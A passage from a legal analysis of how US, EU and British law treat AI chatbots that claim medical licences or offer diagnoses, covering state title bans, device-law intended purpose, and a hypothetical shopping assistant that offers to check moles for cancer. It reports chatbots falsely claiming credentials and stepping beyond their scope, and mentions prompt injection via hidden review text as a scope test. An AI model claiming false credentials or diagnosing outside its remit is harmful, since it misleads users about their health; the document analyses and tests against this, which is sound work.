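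Character Technologies is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, to the fullest extent bankruptcy law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). That could protect the buyer from liability for what Emilie told the investigator, but it seems unlikely to cover new conversations. If one of the platform's characters claims a Pennsylvania licence in 2027, the new owner will be running the model, and the board could sue again on the same theory.

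### Laws written for the claim itself

Several legislatures have banned AI systems from posing as clinicians rather than keep relying on old licensing statutes. The bans differ most in who they apply to.

California's AB 489 addresses the problem most directly. Athni explains that it bars AI systems from using letters such as MD or RN after a name and prohibits interfaces that falsely imply that the user is dealing with a licensed clinician. The act makes the state's existing restrictions on professional titles enforceable against whoever develops or deploys the system. It covers the system's functionality as well as its advertising, and each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation. A California regulator could therefore act against a company over a sentence its model generated, without first arguing that the model was the company's representative.

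Oregon's HB 2748 bars a "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from using any professional nursing title, according to National Law Review. Delaware's HB 191 uses the same phrase but covers titles in more professions, including "doctor" and "registered nurse", according to Cooley. It also bars nonhuman entities from practising medicine or obtaining a licence to do so.

Read literally, these two bans apply to the software. A chatbot cannot pay a fine or obey an injunction, so a regulator would still have to identify a responsible company. It could then face an argument about user-made characters much like the one in Pennsylvania. A court would probably find a way to hold the operator responsible, since otherwise the bans would achieve nothing. The California wording avoids the argument.

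Athni describes Tennessee's SB 1580 as a ban on AI systems representing themselves as licensed mental or behavioral health professionals, with violations treated as deceptive trade practices. Dechert instead groups it with laws in Nevada and Illinois that restrict AI from providing mental health services at all. The difference matters because the law Athni describes regulates what an AI system claims to be rather than the care it provides. A federal bill, the CHATBOT Act (HR 7985), would prohibit AI systems from impersonating licensed professionals in medicine and other fields.

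| Law | Whom the ban addresses | What it bans | Does intent matter? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 489 | Whoever develops or deploys the AI system | Titles, letters or phrases that falsely imply a licensed clinician | The act doesn't mention it, though the older title rules it extends may have their own conditions | In force since January 2026 |
| Delaware HB 191 | A "nonhuman entity" | Titles such as "doctor" and "registered nurse" | Cooley mentions no such requirement | Enacted in 2026 |
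| Oregon HB 2748 | A "nonhuman entity" | Professional nursing titles | The quoted rule has no such requirement | In force since January 2026 |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | AI systems, in Athni's summary; presumably the businesses behind them | Claims to be a licensed mental or behavioral health professional | Neither summary mentions it | Enacted |
| CHATBOT Act (HR 7985) | AI systems, in Athni's summary | Impersonating a licensed professional | The summary doesn't mention it | Introduced in the House; still a bill in June 2026 |

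A summary can leave out an intent requirement that the full text contains, so the entries for Delaware, Tennessee and the federal bill are less certain than the one for California.

The California, Delaware and Tennessee laws would probably cover Emilie's claims, as would the federal bill if Congress passed it. Her claims would not break the Oregon law, which covers only nursing titles, although a character called Nurse Emilie could break it. None of the title rules would prohibit a chatbot from telling a user that she probably has depression if it didn't claim to be a clinician, but Delaware's separate ban on practising medicine might.

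These laws ignore intent, which makes them easy to enforce but also indiscriminate. A company that has trained its model carefully could still break the law if the model claims one false credential. Suppressing such claims mostly harms fiction. A flat ban on nonhuman entities using nursing titles appears to cover a nurse character in an obvious adventure story, unless a court reads an exception into it.

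Other states have gone beyond restricting claims to be a clinician. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. In May 2026, New York's Senate passed S7263A, a bill under which chatbot operators "shall not waive or disclaim liability" by telling users they are talking to a machine, according to Dechert. The bill would let the attorney general seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. It was awaiting action in the state Assembly when Dechert described it.

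### Why the states acted before the FDA

Lawyers offer several explanations for why a medical board went to court over a chatbot's claims before the FDA had sent even a warning letter about a chatbot.

Chris Robertson, a law and public health professor at Boston University, told Payne that the FDA was giving companies "carte blanche" although Congress had clearly given it authority to act. The FDA declined to tell Payne whether AI doctor chatbots fall under federal regulation.

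Cooley attributes the FDA's inaction on chatbots to timing and limited resources, and says states currently seem more willing to commit their own resources to the problem. Limited resources can't be the whole explanation, because in 2025 the FDA sent twelve letters about breast binders and argued with WHOOP for months. It could have sent a letter to a chatbot company if it had considered the matter urgent and the case sound.

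The FDA may also regard chatbots that act as doctors as a matter for the states, and a pilot in Utah provides some support for this. In the pilot, which began in January 2026, a chatbot from the company Doctronic evaluates patients and renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Utah's medical licensing board wanted the state to stop it. Daniel Zinsmaster, a lawyer at Dinsmore & Shohl, told Payne that the FDA had in the past deferred to state frameworks where state law authorised the conduct, and that it had described the Utah program as outside its purview.

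This is a weak legal argument for the FDA to stay out. Robertson responds that practising medicine "doesn't make you not a medical device", and Utah's director of AI policy agrees that the state's exemption doesn't affect federal law. The argument also can't explain why the FDA has been silent about Emilie, since Pennsylvania authorised nothing. It may still be an accurate description of how the agency tends to behave.

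To bring its licensing case, Pennsylvania needed an investigator, a free account and a conversation. It didn't have to meet the demands of device law, such as defining the product's intended use, dealing with the wellness exclusion or showing that the model's words were evidence of anyone's plans. Troutman expects that any state with a broad ban on unlicensed practice could copy the approach without passing an AI law. This may also have a political advantage, because the Trump administration has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and a decades-old rule against impersonating doctors would be awkward to challenge.

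Pennsylvania had also been looking for such cases, which made it more likely to find them. In February it set up a process for reporting bots that might be practising without a licence, along with a task force that now has twelve members. The Shapiro Administration promoted the suit as the first of its kind announced by a governor.

This explains well why states moved first on credential claims. It doesn't explain why the FDA hasn't acted against chatbots that name diseases, where it would have a stronger case than it does on credential claims and a licensing board would have a harder one. Robertson's view that the agency is choosing not to act seems to fit the record best, though the agency may be holding back as much from doubt about how the intended use rules apply as from any wish to spare the companies.

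## Intended purpose in European and British law

A chatbot's claims about itself could also matter under European device law, but who made a statement and where it appeared matter more there. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), covers software that its manufacturer intends for purposes such as diagnosing, predicting, monitoring or treating disease. It applies in the EU and Northern Ireland. England, Wales and Scotland use separate regulations from 2002.

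### The materials that count

Under Article 2(12) of the MDR, a device's intended purpose depends on what its manufacturer has said about its use in certain places:

- on the label;
- in the instructions for use;
- in "promotional or sales materials or statements";
- in the clinical evaluation, which is the manufacturer's assessment of the clinical evidence for its device.

Unlike the US regulation, the European definition doesn't mention a product's design or the circumstances of its distribution. Read literally, it leaves out the internal emails and design evidence that an American prosecutor could use.

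The British definition is shorter still. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's device regulator, reprints it in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), its guidance on AI tools that record and summarise medical consultations. For most devices, the definition covers data that the manufacturer supplies on the labelling, in the instructions for use or in promotional materials, but it doesn't mention "statements". The wording closely follows a 1993 EU directive that the MDR replaced.

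| Evidence of a medical purpose | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website or advertisement | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Salesperson's spoken claim | Counts | Counts, as a sales statement | Not listed |
| Internal plan or email | Counts | Not listed | Not listed |
| Product's design | Counts | Not listed, but the product must be capable of a medical function | Not listed, but the MHRA considers actual functionality |
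| Known medical use by customers | May count | Not listed | Not listed |
| Model's unscripted claim | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled, though the MHRA has commented on unintended outputs |

### What the Court of Justice has decided

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on *Brain Products* (C-219/11) in November 2012, under the old directive. The case concerned ActiveTwo, the Dutch company BioSemi's system for recording electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. According to Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012), researchers used it to study cognition, and BioSemi had not designed it for diagnosis or treatment. Building Better Healthcare's *Court ruling on medical device classification closes regulatory loophole* reports that BioSemi's competitor Brain Products argued that the system was a medical device whatever BioSemi intended.

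The competitor had some support in the directive's text, which listed investigating a physiological process as a purpose without saying that the investigation had to be medical. The court nevertheless held that a product falls outside the directive if its manufacturer does not intend it for a medical purpose. A commentator in Hospital Pharmacy Europe welcomed the result, since a more literal reading could have made toothbrushes and false nails medical devices.

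There may be an exception for products that have no use outside medicine. William Fry's *Advocate General clarifies definition of medical devices* reports that the court's Advocate General, who gives it a non-binding opinion before it rules, would treat such a product as a device even if the manufacturer didn't describe it that way. Building Better Healthcare attributes this view to the ruling itself. That is probably a mistake, because the commentator in Hospital Pharmacy Europe thought it was still unclear how courts would treat such a product. The exception would be of little use against a general-purpose chatbot, which has many uses outside medicine, but it could matter for an app that only checks photos of moles for melanoma.

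In *Snitem* (C-329/16), the Court of Justice applied the directive to software. France required a national certificate for programs that help doctors to prescribe drugs. Philips France and Snitem, a trade association, objected that some of these programs were already medical devices with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules, so France could not demand a second approval. The court agreed in its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017) that a software function is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to check a drug the doctor is considering for harmful interactions or excessive doses, even if the software never acts on anyone's body.

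The judges also said that software, including general-purpose software, does not become a device just because it is used in a medical setting. Its intended purpose, "defined by the manufacturer", must be specifically medical. This helps the developer of a general-purpose model. But the manufacturers in *Snitem* wanted their software to be classed as a device, so the court did not have to consider a manufacturer that denied a medical purpose its product seemed to have.

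Under *Snitem*, a program can also be partly a device. Only the medical modules need a CE mark, and the manufacturer has to identify where each module begins and ends. This is straightforward for a prescribing program with a separate drug-interaction checker, but much harder for a chatbot that discusses recipes and drug doses in the same text box.

The newest ruling, *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24) of July 2, 2026, is about blank plastic wristbands for identifying patients. The American company Zebra made them, and said in its promotional material that good wristbands help staff give the right drug to the right patient. It also cited statistics on medical errors. A German trade association argued that the distributor should have checked the wristbands for a CE mark.

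According to Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026), the court accepted that promotional material can help establish an intended purpose, but only if it describes how people are meant to use the product. Zebra described that use as identifying patients, and the error statistics were only context. The court added that a product must also be objectively capable of a medical function, which a blank wristband is not. Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?* and Cuatrecasas' *Is my product a medical device?* also describe a two-part test, and a product must meet both parts.

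The court also said that a missing clinical evaluation does not by itself keep a product outside the MDR. Article 2(12) joins the clinical evaluation to the other materials with the word "and", so a company that had never carried one out might otherwise have argued that its product had no intended purpose.

### Whether a chatbot's reply is one of these materials

Osborne Clarke draws two formal conditions from the wristband ruling. The information about intended use must come from the manufacturer, and it must appear in one of the places that Article 2(12) lists. It is hard to argue that an AI model's unscripted statement, such as "I can diagnose your rash", meets either condition.

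The phrase "promotional or sales" most naturally describes both the materials and the statements, so a statement has to help sell the product to count. A greeting that offers to diagnose rashes does this, and arguably so does an answer to a new user who asks what the app can do. A diagnosis such as "That rash is probably shingles" does not help sell the product.

A regulator could instead try to treat a model's claims about itself as part of the label. The MDR defines a label as written, printed or graphic information on the device itself or its packaging, and an app's screen is the closest thing it has to a surface. But this reading would turn everything the app displays into labelling, including the diagnosis. Instructions for use are a more promising category, because the MDR defines them as information from the manufacturer about a device's purpose and proper use. If a company replaces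 its help page with a chatbot, the chatbot's answer to "What should I use you for?" serves the same function as that page.

A regulator would find it harder to show that the manufacturer supplied the sentence. A greeting in the system prompt plainly comes from the company, but a reply that one user spent ten minutes coaxing out probably doesn't. If the company saw the offer in testing and left it in place, a regulator could argue that the company knowingly supplied it with the model. The court in *Diagramm Halbach* read the manufacturer's information from the recipient's perspective, which would help a regulator show that a reply sounded like a serious offer, but not that it came from the manufacturer.

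Attribution therefore matters more in Europe than in the United States. An American regulator who can't attribute a model's words to the company can still use them as evidence of the product's design or of what the company knew. Article 2(12) provides no similar alternative, so on a literal reading a sentence the manufacturer didn't supply has no bearing on intended purpose.

The requirement of a medical function will rarely keep a chatbot outside device regulation, because almost any current language model can suggest what disease a person might have. Most disputes will therefore be about what the manufacturer has said. The requirement does make claims about credentials less important. If a company limits a character to discussing recipes, calling it a psychiatrist should not be enough to make it a device.

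### Whether function overrides a disclaimer

Lawyers often warn chatbot companies that a disclaimer will not help them. *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI*, by the Austrian law firm DORDA, puts this strongly, saying that regulation follows "actual functionality" and that a chatbot that analyses symptoms or suggests diagnoses is a medical device "regardless of how it is marketed". It attributes to "EU guidance" the view that intended purpose comes from a system's actual behavior, but cites no passage.

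The main EU guidance on qualifying software gives this claim little support. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of representatives from all the member states, first published it as *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019). The revised version came out on June 17, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). Under the revised version, the intended purpose "as described by the manufacturer" is relevant to whether software qualifies, and the description must cover every function that serves a medical purpose.

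Under the MDCG guidance, the software's function still matters. Software that only retrieves records, like a library catalogue, is not a device. Software that analyses, interprets or creates medical information may be one, but only if that work has a medical intended purpose. A search feature that uses language processing can also qualify if it contributes to a medical purpose. The committee explicitly excludes risk of harm as a criterion for deciding whether software is a device. DORDA, by contrast, includes the potential for real harm among the questions that should decide this.

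The guidance isn't binding, but *Brain Products* and *Snitem* are, and both refer to the manufacturer's purpose. The best authority for DORDA's position is the Advocate General's exception for purely medical products. Osborne Clarke also warns that a product that meets the definition of a device stays within the MDR even if its medical language is deleted. But in *Diagramm Halbach* the court relied on function to find that a product was not a device, and did not hold that a medical function is enough to make it one.

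DORDA's claim is therefore too strong for a general-purpose chatbot. It is much more plausible for a dedicated symptom checker, because the manufacturer will have written screens, feature names and help pages that present the app as a way to find out what is wrong. A disclaimer contradicts the manufacturer's own description of the app, and a regulator can rely on that description without arguing that function overrides the stated purpose.

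### Daily walks and other hard cases

Advice that is ordinary in one product can be treatment in another. In *Reaching the last mile?*, Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) consider a chatbot that tells people a daily walk can improve their well-being. If a company offers the chatbot to the general public, this advice would usually fall outside the MDR, but if the company intends it for stroke survivors and presents walking as a way to recover movement, the same advice may count as therapy.

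The paper grew out of work on a chatbot for stroke patients leaving hospital in the Czech Republic. Two researchers in human-computer interaction listed the choices a designer would face and assessed each against EU law. Four legal scholars then reviewed the assessments, and the group repeated the process three times until it agreed. The results are informed opinion, and no regulator has tested them. The table gives some of the choices the group thinks can change a chatbot's status.

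| Design choice | Probably not a device | More likely a device |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Anyone who downloads it from an app store | Stroke patients who receive it at discharge as part of their follow-up care |
| Role | Explains what aphasia is | Says whether a user can drink wine with her stroke medication |
| Response to symptoms | Lists common signs of a stroke | Tells a user with those signs to seek emergency care |
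| Medication times | Repeats the time in the patient's record | Corrects a patient who has the time wrong |
| Unprompted advice | Shows everyone the same tip of the day | Bases the advice on a user's known condition |
| Health details that users volunteer | Ignores them | Uses them to tailor its advice |
| Questionnaires about recovery | Collects answers for a research registry | Sends answers to clinicians to guide a patient's care |
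| Answers that suggest self-harm | Shows a standard message with a helpline | Alerts a clinician automatically |

A company whose chatbot asks about suicidal thoughts, as in the last row, could be liable under national law if it ignores a worrying answer. But an automatic alert would probably make the chatbot a device in Class IIb, the second highest of the EU's four risk classes. The helpline message avoids this problem but does less for someone in danger.

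A company can certify a Class I device itself, but any higher class needs review by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices against the rules. Marsfeldt and colleagues expect that a chatbot whose specific advice makes it a medical device will be at least Class IIa. They don't think generative technology itself makes a chatbot a medical device, but it makes approval harder because nobody can check every answer in advance. They cite Prof. Valmed, a tool that retrieves answers from a controlled database, as the first chatbot with Class IIb certification for supporting diagnosis and treatment.

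According to the paper, occasional odd replies do not change a chatbot's regulatory status, even if they sound like a doctor's. If the chatbot repeatedly contradicts its stated purpose, however, a regulator may conclude that the company has described it wrongly. The chatbot's actual role matters, so a product marketed as an "AI doctor" might only be an educator, while a modestly named one might act as a clinician.

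This is a sensible way to separate isolated errors from repeated ones, but it's hard to derive from Article 2(12). Marsfeldt and colleagues don't explain how a repeated reply becomes information that the manufacturer supplied. The missing step may be the company's decision to keep selling the chatbot under a description it knows is false. A court could also more simply treat the replies as evidence that the written description is unreliable.

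The group thinks general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT typically fall outside the MDR, even though people also tell them about their illnesses, because their makers don't intend them for medicine and warn users not to rely on them for health advice. The paper therefore gives disclaimers some weight, at least for these products.

### The British position

The MHRA first commented on language models in March 2023, in a short blog post titled *Large Language Models and software as a medical device*. It said that a model is unlikely to be a medical device if it is only for general purposes and its developer does not claim it can be used medically. A model is likely to be a device if someone develops, adapts or directs it towards a medical purpose, or if its developer claims that it can serve one. The agency acknowledged that it might be difficult for such models to meet the requirements for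 devices, but said they were not exempt.

In the same year, Stephen Gilbert and colleagues took a firmer line in a *Nature Medicine* comment entitled "Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices". Under the approach in the MHRA's post, many such chatbots would not be regulated as medical devices.

The post was still online in June 2026 with no notice of withdrawal, and nothing has clearly replaced it as a statement on general-purpose models. The MHRA's guidance of July 29, 2026 on AI scribes goes further on some points. It is not law, and it covers only products that turn speech into notes and similar documents. But many of these products run on general-purpose models, and the guidance explains how the agency interprets intended purpose for them.

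The MHRA's guidance comes close to answering whether an unscripted statement can change a product's status. It recognises that a generative product will sometimes go beyond its intended purpose, whether or not a user prompts it to. "User misuse and unintended outputs" do not "inherently introduce new intended purposes", so one stray offer to diagnose a rash should not make an AI scribe a medical device. But the MHRA expects manufacturers to design products that behave consistently with the claims made about them, and tells manufacturers to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the product's design and presentation. The word "inherently" leaves room for a different answer if the offers are frequent and the company does nothing about them.

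The MHRA is stricter about disclaimers. A general statement such as "this product is not for diagnosis" does not show that a product isn't a device if the company makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, for instance on its website or in a sales presentation. One example is a scribe whose optional "generated insights" feature suggests diagnoses and treatments. The company says the product only summarises consultations, and it puts a warning next to the feature. The MHRA still considers the product a device, because the company promotes the insights in its sales material and highlights them on screen. Since the company advertised the feature, the example doesn't show that its function alone would have made the product a device.

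The agency also considers warnings the weakest way to reduce risk and wants companies to try safer design first. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes* points out that makers of medical devices must already manage foreseeable misuse. The law firm finds it unclear what the guidance means for AI scribes.

Another example is hard to reconcile with the EU's wristband ruling. A scribe that only summarises consultations is not a device, but the MHRA says that an identical one becomes a device if its maker claims it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". In the EU, the maker could argue that a summary performs no medical function, however the product is advertised. Court of Justice rulings made since the end of 2020 don't bind British courts, so the same product could now have a different status in Britain than in the EU.

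Some people who advise the MHRA would give a model's words more weight. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes a workshop on February 5, 2026, where delegates from industry, health care and regulators discussed products built on language models. They thought software was likely to be a device if it told a user "You have this disease", but not if it said "You may have this disease". In the first case, they felt that the company's stated intent and a simple disclaimer would not be enough to avoid regulation. The report says that these views are not MHRA policy.

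A company could easily exploit the distinction between "have" and "may have" by training its model to add "may" to every diagnosis. The distinction also fits poorly with existing guidance, summarised in the workshop report, that even an indicative diagnosis may be enough to imply direct diagnosis when the public uses the software. The workshop delegates could not say whether telling someone she is anaemic differs from telling her she has low iron.

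Numan was a clearer case for the delegates. Its AI health coach is currently a wellness product, but the company planned to have it explain users' blood test results. The delegates thought the coach might approach the boundary between a wellness product and a medical device once it interpreted a person's own medical data, or once the company claimed that it could manage, diagnose or treat a condition. In a version of the walking example, they also suggested that advice to take 10,000 steps a day could become medical when the user is on obesity medication.

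The commentary from DORDA, Osborne Clarke and Sidley and the paper by Marsfeldt and colleagues cite no European or British decision that relied on a chatbot's own output. The Court of Justice has dealt with a brain recorder, prescribing software and wristbands, none of which could generate statements about itself. Many products could raise the question. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a survey of 1,055 customised health chatbots available in September 2024, none of which was approved as a medical device in the EU, the United States or Australia. In 59% of them, the name or description presented the chatbot as a medical expert, such as a doctor or therapist.

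A competitor or trade association, rather than a regulator, might bring the first such case. *Brain Products* began with a competitor's lawsuit, and *Diagramm Halbach* with a trade association's claim under German unfair competition law. A company that has paid to certify its medical chatbot would have good reason to sue an uncertified rival whose chatbot keeps offering to diagnose people.

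## What deployers of general-purpose models have to decide

A company can face medical device regulation without having thought about medicine. Suppose a retailer that sells clothes and cosmetics adds a shopping assistant to its app. It licenses a general-purpose model from another company, writes a system prompt about finding products and tracking orders, and lets customers upload photos for colour matching. A customer uploads a picture of her shoulder and asks for a concealer. The assistant recommends two, then adds, "I can also check your moles for cancer."

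No one at the retailer or the developer wrote that sentence. It is a purpose claim, so state bans on posing as a clinician don't cover it unless the assistant also calls itself a dermatologist.

### Who the manufacturer would be

If the assistant is a device, the retailer is probably its manufacturer under the FDA's 2022 software policy, because the retailer chose the assistant's name, prompt and photo upload feature. The policy's exception for general development tools comes closest to describing the model's developer.

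Device regulation may still apply to the developer, because the statutory definition of a device includes components. If the developer had promoted its model to shops as able to spot skin cancer, that promotion would be evidence of the developer's own intent. The retailer would also find it hard to claim that it didn't expect the model to offer to check for skin cancer.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, which sets no policy, also focuses on the company that makes the finished product. According to the law firm Covington, that company must evaluate the device itself, not just the foundation model (the general-purpose model it is built on). Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, says a foundation model's test results are unlikely to establish how well a product built on it performs, because prompts, guardrails, workflow and the user interface also affect performance.

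This can leave the retailer responsible for behavior it cannot fully control. Hall Render points out that the underlying model may influence what a product refuses to do, while the company building on it has little information about the model. If the offer to check moles came from how the developer trained the model, the retailer can suppress it but may not be able to remove it.

### From launch day to the third week

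On launch day there is little evidence of medical intent. The retailer's advertising mentions only shopping, the photo upload has an obvious use in matching colours, and nobody at the company knows about the offer. A regulator's best argument would be that the sentence is the retailer's own expression because it appeared under the retailer's brand. As with the offer to diagnose a rash, that argument depends on whether the model produces the sentence regularly or produced it by chance, which one screenshot can't show.

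In the third week a customer complains that the assistant told him a mole on his back looked harmless, and that his doctor has since removed a melanoma. Customer service refunds his last order and files the message under "app feedback". The company now has notice of the problem, even if nobody senior has read the message.

An engineer eventually searches the logs and finds that 180 of the 90,000 conversations mentioning skin, or one in 500, contain an offer to check moles. The low rate supports the retailer's claim that it didn't design the assistant to do this. But most of the 180 customers had asked ordinary questions about cosmetics, so the retailer can't blame them for prompting the offer. The FDA's 2021 limit on using a company's knowledge as evidence doesn't help the retailer either, because the assistant has no authorised medical use.

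What the retailer does next will probably matter more than the sentences themselves. If it removes the offer within days, the log search becomes evidence that it didn't want the behavior. If a product manager instead postpones the fix until after Christmas because customers who received the offer return more often, a regulator would learn more about the company's purpose from that decision than from all 180 offers. If the marketing department then advertises a "skin check", the company will have little basis for denying a medical purpose.

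### Stopping the behavior or narrowing the product

The cheapest response is to block both the assistant's offers to assess moles and any assessments it produces, and leave it otherwise unchanged. Blocking only the offers would remove the claim about the assistant's purpose but leave the medical output. The assistant could still show a fixed message that a changing mole is worth showing to a doctor, since that is general information and not an analysis of the customer's photo.

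The retailer could also narrow what the product does. For instance, it could send photos to a simple colour-matching program instead of the language model, and limit the model to catalogue entries and prepared replies. FDA oversight depends heavily on the software's task. Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) gives the example of a tool that only transcribes clinical notes, which would probably fall outside FDA oversight until it began to generate diagnostic content.

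Narrowing a model is more reliable than asking a general model to behave like a narrow one. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues, who argue for restricting AI systems to their intended domains, warn that users can often get around both system prompts and safety training. But a narrow assistant loses much of what makes a language model attractive. A clothes shop's chatbot, for example, may no longer be able to answer a parent's reasonable question about whether a wool jumper is likely to irritate a child's eczema.

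The table compares the controls available to the retailer. The legal effects are inferences from the intended use rules, since no regulator or court has ruled on a case like this.

| Control | Effect on the product | Effect on the retailer's legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the system prompt | The model receives an instruction not to assess skin, which it may not follow | Written evidence of what the company wanted, though weaker once the logs show the instruction failing |
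| Further training | Makes the offer less likely across many phrasings | Evidence of real effort, but training the model to assess moles better would suggest a medical purpose |
| Output filter | A separate program blocks a reply before the customer sees it | A blocked claim reaches nobody, so it can hardly serve as promotion |
| Scope tests | Measure how often the assistant strays before release | Evidence of care if the company acts on the results, and of knowledge if it doesn't |
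| Log review | Finds out what real customers received | The same two effects, but stronger because the customers are real |
| Correction of false statements | Tells affected customers that the assistant cannot assess moles | Shows that the company rejects the claim |
| Marketing that matches behavior | Leaves the model unchanged but affects what customers ask for | Keeps the company's own words from supplying a medical purpose |

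The retailer shouldn't rely on the system prompt alone. GPT-4 gave device-like advice in every emergency that Weissman and colleagues first presented, even though their prompt forbade it. Models also tend to follow instructions less reliably in long conversations than in a single exchange, especially when the user persists.

Corrections are the most urgent safety control, because some customers may be ignoring a dangerous mole. The retailer can find the 180 conversations and write to those customers, asking them to disregard what the assistant said and see a doctor about any mole that worries them. Its lawyers may worry that the message will look like an admission, and the FDA's draft policy on corrections wouldn't protect the retailer, since it excludes a firm's own false statements. But the retailer would find it harder to defend saying nothing once it knew about the problem.

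Marketing needs attention even if nobody advertises a medical feature. If a banner on a retailer's skincare page invites customers to "ask me anything about your skin", they are more likely to ask about moles, and the retailer could no longer describe those questions as entirely unprompted.

### Testing whether the assistant stays in scope

The FDA's discussion paper proposes a test that the retailer could adapt. Innolitics lists ten elements that the agency might use to evaluate generative devices. One of them, "scope maintenance and boundary adherence", covers whether a product stays within its purpose under pressure, including emotional manipulation, gradual drift over a long conversation, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. A product also fails if it refuses too much.

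For the shopping assistant, the tests might include:

- a frightened customer whose appointment is three weeks away and who begs the assistant just to look;
- a product review with hidden text telling the assistant to act as a dermatologist;
- a conversation that moves from concealer to a mole, and then to whether the mole looks worse than it did last month.

The retailer's test would also need ordinary questions that the assistant should answer. A filter that blocks every message containing the word "mole" might stop all the medical conversations in the test, but it would also block a customer who wants concealer for a mole and a gardener who wants a mole trap. If the test counted only unwanted medical answers, this filter would get a perfect score, as would an assistant that refused every message.

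To run such a test, the retailer must first write down what the assistant is for. That document is itself useful evidence if the product matches it. Choosing a passing score is harder. A rate of one in 500 might be tolerable for wrong shoe sizes, but it is hard to defend for offers involving cancer. Lenz notes that the FDA's paper doesn't explain how companies should write the design requirements that acceptance criteria would be based on.

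Tests before launch also miss things that real customers do, so the retailer needs to check its logs. Random sampling is a poor way to find rare behavior. If the model makes an offer in one of every 500 skin conversations, a reviewer who reads 200 randomly chosen ones has about a one in three chance of finding even one offer. She would need to read about 1,500 for a 95% chance. Searching for words such as "mole" and "melanoma" is much quicker, but it misses any wording that nobody thought to search for, so a sensible company would use both methods.

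### What clearance looked like for UpDoc

If the retailer decides to check moles, it needs FDA authorisation. The best available example of a cleared conversational product is UpDoc, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA cleared it (K253281) on December 23, 2025, 85 days after receiving the application.

According to the clearance letter and the company's attached summary (FDA, 2025), a health care provider first sets the patient's treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rules for adjusting a dose. The patient then uses voice, chat or manual entry to report glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken. UpDoc calculates the next instruction from the provider's plan.

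The company told the FDA that UpDoc "does not interpret or diagnose symptoms". If a patient reports a symptom that the plan covers, the software may change the dose, or it may lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention. It always locks if the plan doesn't mention the symptom. It limits each dose adjustment to 20% unless the provider chooses another limit.

UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an older insulin calculator with the same intended use. Patients enter their data into d-Nav by keypad. The company supported UpDoc's application with software, cybersecurity and usability testing, but no clinical testing. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* states that UpDoc is available only on prescription and is not for patients with type 1 diabetes. The FDA also approved a plan that lets the company make certain changes, such as adding languages or new insulin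 products, without a new application. Those changes must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

Neither document mentions a language model. The company announced in June 2026 that the product includes patient-facing language models, according to HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026). This omission may be why the Congressional Research Service found no sign of a generative device among the FDA's authorisations. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* infers that the conversational part turns what patients say into structured data, which goes to the provider's protocol. It also points out that adding this part did not require the company to use the De Novo process.

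UpDoc's clearance shows that a conversational model can be part of a cleared device when something else makes the medical decision, but it leaves open whether the FDA would clear a model that makes the decision itself. The published summaries don't report any test of how often UpDoc's conversational part makes claims beyond its cleared use, so they offer little guidance on unscripted statements.

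The retailer can't copy this arrangement, because judging a mole is the medical decision and there is no doctor's protocol to calculate it from. If it could license a skin analysis program that the FDA had authorised for consumers, it could come closer by having the assistant pass the photo to that program and display only the program's result. The retailer might still need its own clearance for the combined product.

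Clearance would also bring continuing duties that few companies are used to, including reporting adverse events and maintaining a quality system. According to UpDoc's clearance letter, a company needs a new 510(k) for a major change in intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an approved change plan covers it. This requirement is difficult to meet for a company that uses someone else's model.

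### When the developer changes the model

A developer can update its model without asking the retailer, and the assistant may then behave differently. For example, an assistant that has stopped offering to check moles could start again after an update. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate a fixed version and advance notice of changes. In 2024 it also proposed repeating a performance test every night to catch unannounced updates. Both ideas would help the retailer even if it never applied for clearance.

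The FDA hasn't decided how to handle such updates when the product is a device. Arnold & Porter reports that the options range from the manufacturer documenting a change in its own quality system to the FDA authorising the change before it takes effect. Lenz adds that existing quality rules require new checks when a company changes a design, but a generative product's performance may drift without any distinct change.

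The discussion paper also proposes a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". A developer would give the FDA confidential information about its model, and device makers could refer to the file in their applications with the developer's permission. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to how a maker of gel capsules can show the FDA its recipe while keeping it secret from a drug company. The file might describe the model's training data, known failures, guardrails and commitments to announce updates.

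Hall Render stresses that the file would not clear the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective for its intended users. This seems right, because a developer can't know every prompt and interface its customers will use with the model, and the same model might help one company sell concealer and another calculate insulin doses.

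Developers might not submit a voluntary file. The FDA's paper, as quoted by Innolitics, acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose". A developer that sells mostly to shops and banks gains little from giving a medical regulator a list of its model's failures. The file also wouldn't help a retailer that never applies for clearance, though that retailer may know just as little about how the model works.

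### Who should answer for failures

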